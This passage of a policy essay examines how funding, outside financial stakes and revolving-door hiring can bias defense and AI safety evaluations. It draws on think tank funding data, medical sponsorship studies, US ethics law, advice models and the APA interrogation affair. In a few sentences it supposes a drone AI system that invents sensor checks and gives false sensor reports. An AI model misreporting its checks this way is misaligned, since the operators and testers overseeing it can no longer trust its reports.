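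The institute then published a database of think tank funding. *Big Ideas and Big Money* (Freeman and Cleveland-Stout, 2025), the brief that introduced it, reported that the hundred largest defense companies, plus a few other contractors, gave at least $34.7 million to 50 leading American think tanks from 2019 to 2023. Eighteen of the 50 revealed no donors, so the true sum is probably higher. Three think tanks received $20.9 million of the total, and the Atlantic Council alone received $10.2 million, or about $2 million a year. An even split would have given each think tank about $139,000 a year, which is too little to control a large one. Direct payments from the US government were far larger, at $1.49 billion or more, and about $1.4 billion of that went to RAND. RAND refuses money from firms whose main business is supplying the Pentagon, which protects it from arms makers but doesn't reduce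 its dependence on the Pentagon.

Occasionally someone documents how a sponsor affects a report's text. According to the Quincy Institute, the New York Times reported that the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, regularly briefed a defense contractor on a project the contractor was funding and let it suggest changes to early drafts. A sponsor's comments may correct real errors, but if no one else gets to comment, errors that favor the sponsor go uncorrected.

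### What medicine can add

Medical researchers have much better evidence on whether funding affects conclusions, because many teams test similar drugs with money from different sources. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), published by Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

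| What Cochrane compared | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product worked favored the sponsor | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favored the sponsor | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favored the sponsor | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that favorable results were 27 percent more common in company-sponsored studies. If 50 of every 100 other studies favored a product, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored ones would. The evidence on harms is inconclusive because its interval runs from well below 1 to well above it. In the last row, company-sponsored papers were less likely to draw conclusions that matched their own data, so some of the effect arose when researchers described what their results meant.

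Cochrane also checked whether the company-sponsored studies were less rigorous. It found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, hid those assignments, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Company-sponsored studies more often reported adequate blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. So a study can pass the usual quality checks and still favor its sponsor. An outside reviewer who found no fault with the drone researcher's test methods would not have ruled out a funding effect.

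But companies may sponsor studies of drugs that they have good reason to think will work, which could produce part of the difference without any bias. Trials that compare one drug with another can partly test this explanation. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Among company-sponsored trials, the odds of a result that favored the test drug were about 20 times higher when its own maker had paid, and the odds of a favorable conclusion were about 35 times higher, after controlling for other factors such as sample size. The confidence intervals are very wide (4 to 93 and 7 to 168), so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still, companies' preference for testing promising drugs can't easily explain this pattern, because a statin cannot be better than its rival when one company pays and worse when the other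 does. A sponsor might get the result it prefers without misreporting anything, by choosing which doses to compare or which patients to enroll.

More recent trials show a smaller difference. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those industry funded jointly with others.

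Animal studies of statins seem to show the opposite pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found favorable results in 9 of 19 company-funded studies and 18 of 25 studies without company funding. The difference could be chance, but it could also reflect companies' incentives. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials wants accurate results, because it loses a great deal of money if an animal study makes a useless drug look good. Once the drug is on the market, the company has more to gain from a flattering result.

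### Does the funding effect carry over to the military?

The Pentagon's interests probably change in the same way. An office that funds early research on a new kind of AI would like to know about fatal flaws before it spends more, which fits the funding calls that described deep learning as fragile. A program office that must field a finished system in the spring has interests closer to those of a company with a drug on the market. I therefore expect any effect of military funding to be weakest in early research and strongest in late testing, where the drone researcher works, though nobody seems to have checked this.

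Funding can probably bias AI evaluations in the same way it biases drug trials, because evaluations leave at least as much room for choice. The sponsor can pick footage shot in clear weather, compare the system with tired analysts instead of rested ones, or set a pass mark after seeing the first results. Each choice can be defensible, and a report can describe them all accurately and still favor the sponsor.

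The size of the effect found in medicine can't be applied to military AI research. Cochrane could calculate its ratios because thousands of trials measured similar outcomes and most had disclosed funders. A military AI system may get only one evaluation, with one sponsor and a secret report, so there is nothing to compare it with. It also isn't always obvious which conclusion a military sponsor would prefer. An office whose budget depends on the danger of deceptive AI may welcome evidence that deception is common. A safety researcher who works for that office could feel pressure to exaggerate a fault that a colleague nearby feels pressure to play down.

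### Who decides whether she may publish

A funding agreement can restrict a researcher even if she has no clearance and her data are unclassified. How much it restricts her depends largely on whether the Pentagon treats her work as fundamental research.

President Reagan set the federal policy on restricting research results in 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, unlike work such as industrial design and production, whose results people usually keep private for commercial or security reasons. The government is to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify them if national security requires control, so officials are not supposed to restrict a paper merely because it is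 embarrassing.

A standard clause in defense contracts (in its 2016 version) bars contractors from releasing any unclassified information about the contract or a related program to outsiders without written approval from the contracting officer, the official in charge of the agreement. The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before release and include a similar clause in its subcontracts. The restriction doesn't apply to information that is already public or to projects that the contracting officer has declared in writing to be fundamental research. The clause doesn't list the grounds on which the officer may refuse.

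This clause would not stop the drone researcher from publishing her test of a public model on commercial footage if she ran it at a university, on a project that the Pentagon had declared fundamental research. Under her contract, she would need approval to publish the same test from an officer who deals with the program office every week. The clause can also apply to a university researcher if a defense company hires her laboratory as a subcontractor.

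Universities can refuse such terms, but they have reasons to allow exceptions. Widder and colleagues note that Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 percent of its research money from the Pentagon. Its policy requires sponsors to leave publication unrestricted by default, but permits restricted work in certain semi-autonomous units and, by exception, in ordinary academic departments. Two people on the same campus with the same sponsor may therefore have quite different freedom to publish, and readers couldn't tell from the acknowledgments alone which of them needed permission.

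### What happens before renewal

A researcher may also cut a finding before any official sees it. The most direct evidence comes from Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, who interviewed grant managers and current and former staff at think tanks that took money from the nuclear weapons industry. As the Quincy Institute summarizes their study, outright censorship was relatively rare, but nearly all the analysts said they had censored themselves to avoid alienating funders. One former analyst called their institute's output "a kind of propaganda". People who are unhappy with their employer may be more willing to give such interviews, and nuclear policy analysts write about matters of opinion more than engineers do. But interviews may be the only way to find self-censorship, because it leaves no trace in a finished report.

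A hypothetical budget can show why researchers might soften findings that a military sponsor would dislike. Suppose a safety research group spends $2 million a year, with $1.2 million (60 percent) coming from one defense contract and $800,000 from other funders. It has $1 million in savings, enough to cover six months of spending. If the group releases a report that the sponsor dislikes, it could lose the contract and most of its income.

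If the sponsor ends the contract, the group still receives $800,000 a year and spends $2 million. The gap is $1.2 million a year, or $100,000 a month, so its savings last 10 months. In general, the time that a group can survive is

months of survival = months of reserves ÷ sponsor's share of the budget

which here is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10. A group with the same savings that got 30 percent of its budget from the sponsor would last 20 months. The formula assumes that the group keeps spending as before and that its other funders stay, and the result changes a good deal if they don't.

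| What happens after the contract ends | Monthly gap | Savings last |
|---|---|---|
| The group cuts nothing | $100,000 | 10 months |
| It cuts spending by 10 percent at once | $83,000 | 12 months |
| It cuts spending by 30 percent at once | $50,000 | 20 months |
| It cuts nothing, and a funder who supplies another 10 percent also leaves | $117,000 | 8.6 months |

Suppose a new funder takes nine months to decide on an application. The group can survive losing its current contract if it applies in the first month and succeeds on the first attempt. If the director thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the report will lose her the contract, and a 50 percent chance that she could not then replace it in time, publishing carries a 15 percent chance of closing the group. She has to weigh that risk on behalf of everyone she employs, and she would lose almost nothing by changing "serious" to "notable"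 in the summary.

She could also delay the report until after renewal. Even if she intends to publish everything eventually, a one-year contract comes up for renewal every year. If the sponsor needs three months to decide and she avoids trouble for three months before that, half of every year is a bad time to publish.

### Whose money would replace it?

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, urge AI researchers to refuse all military money where they can. They suggest turning instead to civilian government grants, professional societies, trustworthy foundations, companies with an ethical mission and crowdfunding. They oppose weapons work on moral grounds, so they would want researchers to refuse even if the money had no effect on anyone's conclusions. They accept that refusing is harder for junior researchers than for tenured professors.

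A researcher who refuses military money to stay independent has to ask what the next sponsor will want. Technology companies are an obvious alternative in AI, and critics have worried about them for years. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares how large technology companies fund academics with how tobacco companies once did. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to such companies.

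Gnewuch, Ruas and their colleagues studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using the acknowledgments to identify their funders. The share with company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022, the last year of their data. Between 2018 and 2022, public and nonprofit funders supported about half of all papers. Acknowledgments miss a lot of support, however, because authors forget to mention sponsors and companies also provide computing power, data and access to models.

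Company-funded papers received a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or nonprofit money and 10 for papers with no declared funding. Company money may steer the field's attention, but it is equally possible that companies fund strong researchers or release software that its users must cite. The evidence for the "greater insularity" in the paper's title is mixed. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers only slightly more than average, and Gnewuch and Ruas found that papers in the other two groups had a stronger tendency to cite papers from their own group. These numbers don't show whether company money changes what a paper concludes, and AI has nothing like the Cochrane review to answer that question.

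Researchers funded by companies may still depend indirectly on the Pentagon. Many large technology companies sell to it, and Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia themselves describe partnerships between technology companies and weapons makers. A company that hopes for a defense contract has its own reasons to dislike a report on military AI, although Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 shows that companies and the Pentagon do not always want the same thing. Foundations have preferences too, and one that funds research out of fear of AI may be slower to renew a researcher's grant if the researcher keeps finding that systems are safer than expected.

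The same calculation applies to the invented group whoever funds it. If it replaces its defense contract with $1.2 million a year from an AI company, it can publish findings the Pentagon dislikes, but it will run out of money in 10 months if it offends the company and loses that funding. If four funders each supplied 15 percent of its budget instead, the group could lose any one of them and keep running for 40 months, unless the same report offended them all.

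## Do outside stakes and the next job bias defense advice?

Research money usually goes to a group, but advisers can also gain personally from what they conclude. They may own shares in a company that their advice would help, or hope to work there later. US law restricts what government officials may do while they have such a stake, and what they may do for a new employer after they leave government. Most of these restrictions don't apply to contractors, or to some of the advice with the most money at stake.

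### When a stake makes advice a crime

The main restriction is a criminal law usually known as section 208. The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, such as a contract or an investigation, in which she knows she has a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The law also treats some others' interests as hers, including those of her spouse, her minor children, any organization where she is an officer, director or employee, and anyone with whom she is negotiating for a job. A federal ethics guide, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, adds that there must be a close causal link between the matter and the financial interest.

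Suppose the drone researcher becomes a Pentagon employee, and her husband owns a large block of shares in the company that built the system. She would need written permission to test the system for the program office, and she would also need it if she were discussing a job with the company. If she stays a contractor, neither the shares nor the job discussions make her work a crime, because section 208 covers only government officers and employees, though her contract might have its own rule.

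A lot depends on what counts as a "particular matter". Pentagon ethics officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that the term covers matters that focus on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable class of them (GAO, *Post-Government Employment Restrictions*, 2021). A policy that affects only makers of military aircraft could qualify. A general study of how armies will fight in 2040 probably would not, though it could be worth more to a drone maker than any single contract if it persuaded the Pentagon to buy drones instead of tanks.

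Many outside advisers serve as special government employees. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* limits them to temporary duties on no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. Section 208 applies to them, but those on advisory committees can get a waiver more easily. To give an ordinary official a waiver, the person responsible for her appointment must decide in advance that her financial interest is too small to be likely to affect her integrity. For a committee member, that person can instead certify that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. An adviser with a billion-dollar stake could therefore qualify if his expertise seemed valuable enough, and the person who decides may be the one who wanted him appointed. Members of the public can request a copy of either waiver.

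The Federal Advisory Committee Act sets rules for the committees themselves. ACUS, a federal agency that studies government procedure, lists the act's aims as open meetings, periodic review of whether each committee is still useful, and a membership that is "fairly balanced" in its points of view. But the act contains no conflict-of-interest rules, as ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* points out, so those come from section 208.

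Section 208 doesn't cover everyone on a committee either. Special government employees give their own best judgment on behalf of the government, according to another ethics guide, *Advisory Committee Members*. Other members are "representatives", who speak for an outside group such as an industry, and the conflict-of-interest laws don't apply to them. This can be reasonable if everyone knows whom a member speaks for. But in 2004 GAO found that some agencies were wrongly appointing most or all of their members as representatives, according to its later *Federal Advisory Committee Act*. An agency that does this can receive what looks like independent expert advice from people whose finances nobody has checked.

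### Who advises the Pentagon on AI?

The Defense Policy Board gives strategic advice to the defense secretary and his deputies. In 2003, nine of its 30 members had ties to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defense contracts over the previous two years, according to a Center for Public Integrity analysis cited by Truthout. When the Pentagon named a new board in 2026, Truthout counted at least eight of 15 members with close ties to the defense industry and foreign governments.

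The apparent rise from 30 percent to 53 percent compares two counts that measure different things. The eight people Truthout describes include Norm Coleman, a lobbyist for Saudi Arabia. Without him the share is seven of 15, or 47 percent. The ties of the other seven also vary widely. Theo Wold is a senior counselor at Palantir, which sells the Pentagon data analysis software, while Michael Pillsbury had joined a defense and AI consulting firm only a week earlier. Truthout is critical of the Pentagon, and a less critical observer might leave some of these people out.

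The best-known new member is Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, an investment firm that backs Anduril, Skydio and other military technology companies with Pentagon contracts. Andreessen had already argued publicly that the United States should pursue AI as hard as it can and avoid regulating it out of fear. His opinions and his investments favor the same policies, so no one can tell from his advice which of them produced it. The Pentagon may also have chosen him for his opinions, in which case the defense secretary would hear the same advice even if Andreessen sold every share. The board itself does not buy anything, and Truthout does not identify any recommendation that a member's investments altered.

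In 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer until the previous November. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Faces Conflict of Interest Questions Over Army Innovation Picks*. In its letter, the fund objected that the executives had kept their jobs in industry and that the Pentagon had already awarded Palantir and its subsidiaries more than $1 billion in contracts. The fund warned of a risk of self-dealing but did not report any instances of it.

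Reserve officers count as special government employees while they are on active duty only for training, and as full officers if they volunteer for more than 130 days of extended duty. Section 208 applies either way and treats an employer's interest as the officer's own, so Sankar may not advise the Army on a Palantir contract without a waiver. It is less clear whether he may advise the Army to use more AI in general, which could benefit Palantir along with its competitors.

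Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026, raises the same question on a larger scale. Hegseth wrote in his commissioning note that the project should identify the weapons troops will need and propose ways to start fielding them, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey will advise the government*. He said that Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and former House speaker Newt Gingrich would "co-lead" it, as Common Dreams' *'Best Minds'?* reported. Luckey co-founded Anduril, which makes military drones. Musk runs SpaceX. According to WXXI News' *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026), SpaceX had won over $8 billion in US defense contracts in 2026 alone, and the Pentagon uses its chatbot, Grok.

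A former senior defense official told NPR that the study could recommend more drones and space equipment, which Musk's and Luckey's companies build, and fewer tanks, which they don't. The Pentagon replied that MITRE, a nonprofit that manages federally funded research, is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and will apply appropriate conflict-of-interest safeguards. The Pentagon would not say whether Musk and Luckey are special government employees or contractors. If they are contractors, section 208 does not apply to them.

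MITRE could help a great deal, because its analysts don't own Anduril and could reject a claim about drones that the evidence doesn't support. But much depends on who picks the questions. If the leaders ask which drones to buy, MITRE could answer correctly without comparing drones with tanks. MITRE also depends on government research money, so its staff may hesitate to contradict three people whom the defense secretary called some of the nation's best minds. Readers can better judge MITRE's independence if the final report includes a recommendation that would cost SpaceX or Anduril money.

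Another former Pentagon official, who was less worried, told NPR that many groups in the Pentagon study future wars, and that recommending something Congress can reject is very different from writing the requirements for a weapon and then bidding to build it. The distinction is fair, and section 208 makes a similar one. But it is weaker when officials soon turn a panel's recommendations into requirements, which Hegseth's note suggests he wants.

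None of these advisers is a safety researcher. They are mostly executives, investors and former politicians, and some have stakes thousands of times larger than anything a typical researcher owns, so their behavior is poor evidence of how a researcher would behave. But a researcher may have to persuade people like them. If the drone researcher reports that the system invents sensor checks, the officials who read her report may also be hearing from people who earn more when the Pentagon fields AI sooner.

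A safety researcher can have a stake of this kind too. Paul Christiano, who led AI safety work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026 and kept a role as a senior technical adviser to the government. The OpenAI Foundation said he would also join the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. According to Financial News (2026), he will stay out of government work related to OpenAI, including tests of its models. This removes the most direct conflict, but a harsh government report on a competitor's model, or a rule for every large AI developer, could still affect OpenAI. Christiano advises a civilian agency, but a researcher who advised the Pentagon while holding a similar post would face the same problem.

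### Why discounting biased advice doesn't fix it

Defenders of such appointments can reply that everyone knows what Musk and Luckey sell, so officials can allow for it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel examined this idea in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an adviser knows something a decision-maker does not. The adviser can say anything without penalty, the decision-maker cannot check it, and both know how far apart their goals are.

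Suppose the defense secretary must decide what share of a weapons budget to spend on drones. As far as he knows, the best share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. His adviser knows the best share, but owns stock in a drone company and wants the secretary to spend 5 percentage points more than that. If the best share is 40 percent, the adviser wants 45.

The secretary might try subtracting 5 points from whatever the adviser recommends. But an adviser who expected this would say 50 instead of 45, and the secretary would then have to subtract 10. The adviser would raise his number again, and soon the secretary could learn nothing from an exact figure.

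Vaguer advice can still be credible. Suppose the adviser may say only "few", "some" or "many" drones. In the model's most informative outcome, he says "few" when the best share is below 13 percent, "some" when it is between 13 and 47 percent, and "many" when it is higher. The secretary responds by spending about 7, 30 or 73 percent, the middle of each range. The adviser has no reason to exaggerate, because the next word up would raise spending too far. If the best share is 10 percent, he would like 15, which is closer to 7 than to 30.

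If each person's loss grows with the square of the distance from the spending he wants, the number of distinguishable messages, N, must satisfy

2N(N − 1)b < 1

where b is the adviser's bias as a fraction of the whole range. With b = 0.05, three messages are possible, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, but four are not, because the result would be 1.2. With b = 0.25, even two messages give exactly 1, which is too high. Only one message is left, so the adviser might as well say nothing.

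| Adviser's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Secretary's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 6 points |
| 0.05 | 3 | 13 points |
| 0.10 | 2 | 18 points |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 29 points |

A bias of only 5 points leaves the secretary with a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 13 points, because the advice he gets loses so much detail. He allows for the bias, so on average he still spends the right amount and the drone company gains nothing. The adviser would do better if he could prove that he had no bias, so an honest expert has a selfish reason to sell her shares before she gives advice.

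Real advice differs from the model in several ways. If the secretary underestimates the bias or shares the adviser's enthusiasm, he will spend too much on drones and the company will gain. Evidence that others can check helps the secretary. A second adviser with the opposite stake, such as a tank maker, may also help, which is one argument for the "fairly balanced" membership that the advisory committee law requires.

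Others can check part of a safety researcher's report. Another tester could repeat her 200 runs and count the false sensor reports, but her judgment that the fault is "minor" is harder to check. If the tests are secret, people without a clearance can't check any of the report. If they know that she has applied for a job with the system's maker, they may learn little from a report that clears the system, even if every word is true.

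### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Section 208 applies to an official who is negotiating for a job, but not to one who only hopes for it. A tester could spend three years wanting to work for the company whose systems she tests, and this would not be a conflict under that law until she and the company began negotiating.

Economists disagree about how the hope of a job in industry affects officials. Some think officials please the companies that might hire them by approving things they should reject. Others think officials try to impress future employers with their skill, and that being strict may be the best way to do so. For example, a law firm that defends banks may want to hire the government lawyer who beat it in court. The two views predict opposite behavior, so researchers can test them by comparing officials' decisions with where they later worked.

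In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann tested whether US patent examiners favor firms that later hire them. Many examiners leave to join law firms that file patent applications, often firms whose applications they used to judge. They compared examiners' decisions on applications from their future employers with the same examiners' other decisions, and with those of colleagues who worked on similar technology. They found that examiners granted roughly 10 to 20 percent more patents to their future employers.

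Other researchers later cited the patents granted to the examiners' future employers less often, which suggests that those patents were worse and that better applications don't explain the leniency. The examiners were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them, including firms in places where they were likely to want to live. Personal loyalty to one firm can't easily explain that. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

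By contrast, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues found in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015) that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, had generally been tougher than their colleagues if they later joined firms that defended the kind of cases they had worked on. Part of the sample, though, showed some signs of leniency. The study traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the commission recovered, whether criminal charges followed, and whether the commission sued the chief executive.

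This comparison is weaker than the one for patents because the commission may give its strongest cases to its best lawyers, whom law firms also most want to hire. Those lawyers might then look tough because they had good cases, whatever they hoped to do next. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that officials go easy on whoever might hire them.

The two findings are consistent if employers reward different things. A firm that files patents benefits when an examiner approves its application, and an examiner can show that he understands the rules without being strict. A law firm that defends companies sells courtroom skill, which a government lawyer demonstrates by winning cases. So the effect on a safety researcher probably depends on whether her likely next employer sells AI systems to the Pentagon or is paid to find faults in them.

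It may also depend on who can read her report. Suppose a job with the drone system's maker would be worth 300 units to her, and calling the fault serious would lower her chance of getting it from 20 to 10 percent, an expected loss of 30 units. Suppose also that a reputation for finding difficult faults would raise her chance of getting a job worth 200 units at a testing company from 10 to 25 percent. That is an expected gain of 30 units, which cancels the loss. But if her report is secret, the testing company may never learn what she found, while the maker probably will, because it has to fix the fault. She then faces only the loss, and in the earlier example with a clearance, the value she would have to put on speaking rises from 40 units to 70.

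This is a guess about incentives that neither study tested. Patent decisions and lawsuits are on the public record, unlike most military test reports. If the guess is right, the evidence that the prospect of a next job makes officials stricter applies less to classified work than the evidence that it makes them more lenient.

### What the Pentagon's numbers can show

In its 2021 report, GAO matched personnel records with tax data to count how many former Pentagon officials worked for large contractors. From 2014 through 2019, 100,660 senior and acquisition officials left the department. Acquisition officials help the Pentagon buy things, for example as program managers or contracting officers. In 2019, 1,718 of those who had left (1.7 percent) worked for one of 14 major contractors, and 1,616 of them were former acquisition officials.

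The small share doesn't mean that few officials care about jobs in industry. GAO counted only people whom the 14 companies hired after 2016 and paid directly. It left out most of the defense industry, including smaller contractors, Palantir and Anduril, as well as any company that mainly develops AI models. It also counted generals together with much more junior buyers. Only 102 of those hired had been senior officials, but without knowing how many senior officials left, readers can't tell whether that was 1 percent of them or 20 percent.

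An earlier count produced a much higher figure. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) found that 52 contractors employed 2,435 former officials in 2006, or roughly 7 percent of the about 35,000 who had left since 2001. This doesn't show that the revolving door has slowed, because GAO's later count covered far fewer companies and started with a much larger group of officials. From a sample of job histories, the 2008 report also estimated that at least 422 of the 2,435 could have worked on contracts connected to their old agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had once overseen. GAO said there could be good reasons for each of these assignments and that it had not been looking for violations.

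Ten contractors told GAO that they had employed 816 such people in 2019, but the government's records showed 1,149, so the companies had missed or left out 29 percent.

Even a perfect count of officials who moved to contractors would not measure bias. An official who moved may have treated her future employer strictly, while another may have softened her reports in the hope of an offer that never came, and the count would miss her. To measure influence, researchers would have to compare the decisions officials made while still in office, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patents. Nobody seems to have done this for people who test military AI.

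### After the official leaves

Former officials can usually take a job with a contractor, but for a time they may not use certain contacts on its behalf. These were the main limits when GAO reviewed them in 2021:

| What a former official may not do | Who must comply | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Accept pay from a contractor | Officials who held certain roles or made certain decisions on its contracts worth over $10 million | 1 year |
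| Represent an employer to their old agency to influence a decision | Senior officials | 1 year |
| Lobby on Pentagon matters, or help others lobby from behind the scenes | Generals, admirals and civilians of similar rank | 1 or 2 years |
| Represent someone on a matter that was under their responsibility in their last year | All former officials | 2 years |
| Represent someone on a matter they worked on personally and substantially | All former officials | For life |

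A contractor can still pay someone during the first year through a division that makes different products. Former officials can also help a new employer behind the scenes with work other than lobbying, as long as they don't contact the agency directly or share nonpublic information. If the drone researcher tested the system as a Pentagon employee, she could probably join its maker the next month and help write the company's reply to her own report, though someone else would have to present it. If she tested it as an outside contractor, these limits would not apply to her.

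Enforcement seems to be light. GAO reported only a handful of known violations by former Pentagon staff in about a decade, and the department's inspector general did not track how many people had been accused. In one 2017 case, a product manager in the Pentagon's digital service sought a job at Amazon while working on a large cloud computing contract. The inspector general found that he had failed to disclose the talks and had lied about them, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

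AI companies now hire from the Pentagon too. The Air Force Research Laboratory's chief information officer moved to OpenAI in 2025 (MeriTalk, *Alexis Bonnell Departs AFRL, Heads to OpenAI*). Anthropic has hired several former National Security Council staff members, according to the Revolving Door Project (2026), a watchdog that criticizes such moves. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as secretary of the Army two months earlier (Rogelberg, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, 2026).

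Former US Army secretary Dan Driscoll will advise OpenAI's leaders and help its teams understand what national security organizations need, according to *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI already had an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems (Rai, *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*). *OpenAI hires former army secretary Dan Driscoll to cybersecurity role* (Vipers) links the appointment to the company's efforts to win government contracts.

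These reports contain no evidence that Driscoll favored OpenAI while he ran the Army. He left after months of conflict with Hegseth, and he had pushed for new technology well before OpenAI hired him. If the rules are still as GAO described them, he can't represent OpenAI to the Army for a year and also faces a temporary ban on lobbying. But he can explain to OpenAI's staff how the Army makes decisions, which may be more useful to them. He is allowed to draw on general experience but not on nonpublic information, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which he is using. His appointment may also lead other officials, including some who decide which AI systems the Pentagon tests, to see an AI company as a good place to go next.

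Former officials can also affect how much the military listens to its own testers. In October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, an investigation of Rhombus Power. The California company's chief executive had claimed that its AI platform forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine months in advance. POGO reviewed emails and military assessments, interviewed officials and former employees, and concluded that Rhombus had often failed to deliver what it advertised.

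Retired generals and former officials had introduced Rhombus's chief executive to military leaders and praised his products. One of them was Michèle Flournoy, who had served in the Obama administration and was an adviser to Rhombus. She was also managing partner of WestExec, a consulting firm that helped Rhombus pitch to commanders. When funding from Special Operations Command was in doubt, the chief executive asked her to talk to its commander. Military officials warned Rhombus staff several times to stop bypassing the normal contracting process. Staff from at least one command believed the company was using its relationships with senior leaders to cover up product failures.

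POGO writes only that these efforts appear to have helped Rhombus, which also won a contract worth up to $200 million. The company may have had better products than the ones in the assessments, and customers may have bought them on their merits. A former vice president has separately sued Rhombus, alleging that it mishandled classified information to exaggerate what its products could do. A company spokesperson said that an outside law firm found no support for his allegations.

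Some military staff did record that the products fell short, so the company's connections had not silenced every evaluator. But a tester who writes such an assessment has to expect the company to call her commander, perhaps through someone the commander used to work for. She might lose the argument even if she owns no shares, doesn't want an industry job and has no doubts about her results.

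## How did the American Psychological Association lose its independence from the Pentagon?

A tester under that kind of pressure might hope for support from her profession. The American Psychological Association, the professional body for psychologists, has more than 120,000 members and an ethics code. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, some psychologists helped the military question prisoners, and in 2005 the association told them they could do so ethically. In 2015, a team of lawyers concluded that association officials had secretly worked out the rules with the Pentagon.

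The association hired the lawyers who investigated it, Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), and opened its files to them. For *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, they reviewed more than 50,000 documents, including many internal emails, and interviewed 148 people. They couldn't compel anyone to talk, had no security clearances and found fewer emails from before 2004, so their account is stronger on what association officials did than on what the Pentagon's leaders wanted. Several people named in the report dispute it, and some have sued.

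### Why the association needed a position

After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the CIA to use "enhanced interrogation techniques", such as waterboarding, forced stress positions and sleep deprivation, on prisoners who would not talk. The Pentagon approved a similar set without waterboarding. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. They also wrote that an interrogator could consult experts to show that he had not meant to cause severe mental pain. A psychologist's advice could therefore help protect an interrogator legally, even if it did not help the interrogation.

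On November 30, 2004, the New York Times reported on a leaked Red Cross document alleging that psychologists at the Guantanamo Bay prison had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture". Gerald Koocher, the association's president-elect, soon suggested a task force. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that he did so partly because he feared that members who cared about human rights would push for a much stricter resolution.

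### Who chose the members?

The association's staff first proposed ten people, four of whom worked for the military. In February 2005 the board set that list aside and asked for nominations.

Two Army psychologists influenced the task force's proposal and membership. Morgan Banks, the senior psychologist at the Army Special Operations Command, headed an Army program that trains soldiers to withstand capture and interrogation. He commented on the wording of the task force proposal before the board voted on it. Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantanamo, insisted that Banks join the task force. The day before the selection committee met, she gave the association's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, a letter about who should serve. It named five of the six Pentagon psychologists whom the committee then chose for the ten-member task force. The investigators found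 no sign that the association had consulted any other group in this way.

The committee also had a binder of 111 nominees, about 70 percent of whom did not work for the military or the government. Nobody expected it to choose at random, but a random draw of ten would have included six or more from the other 30 percent only about 4 percent of the time. People who had worked at Guantanamo knew things that a university professor didn't, but the committee could have invited them as witnesses without giving them a majority. It also made one of the four outsiders, Olivia Moorehead-Slaughter, a non-voting chair, so the Pentagon's psychologists outnumbered the other voting members six to three.

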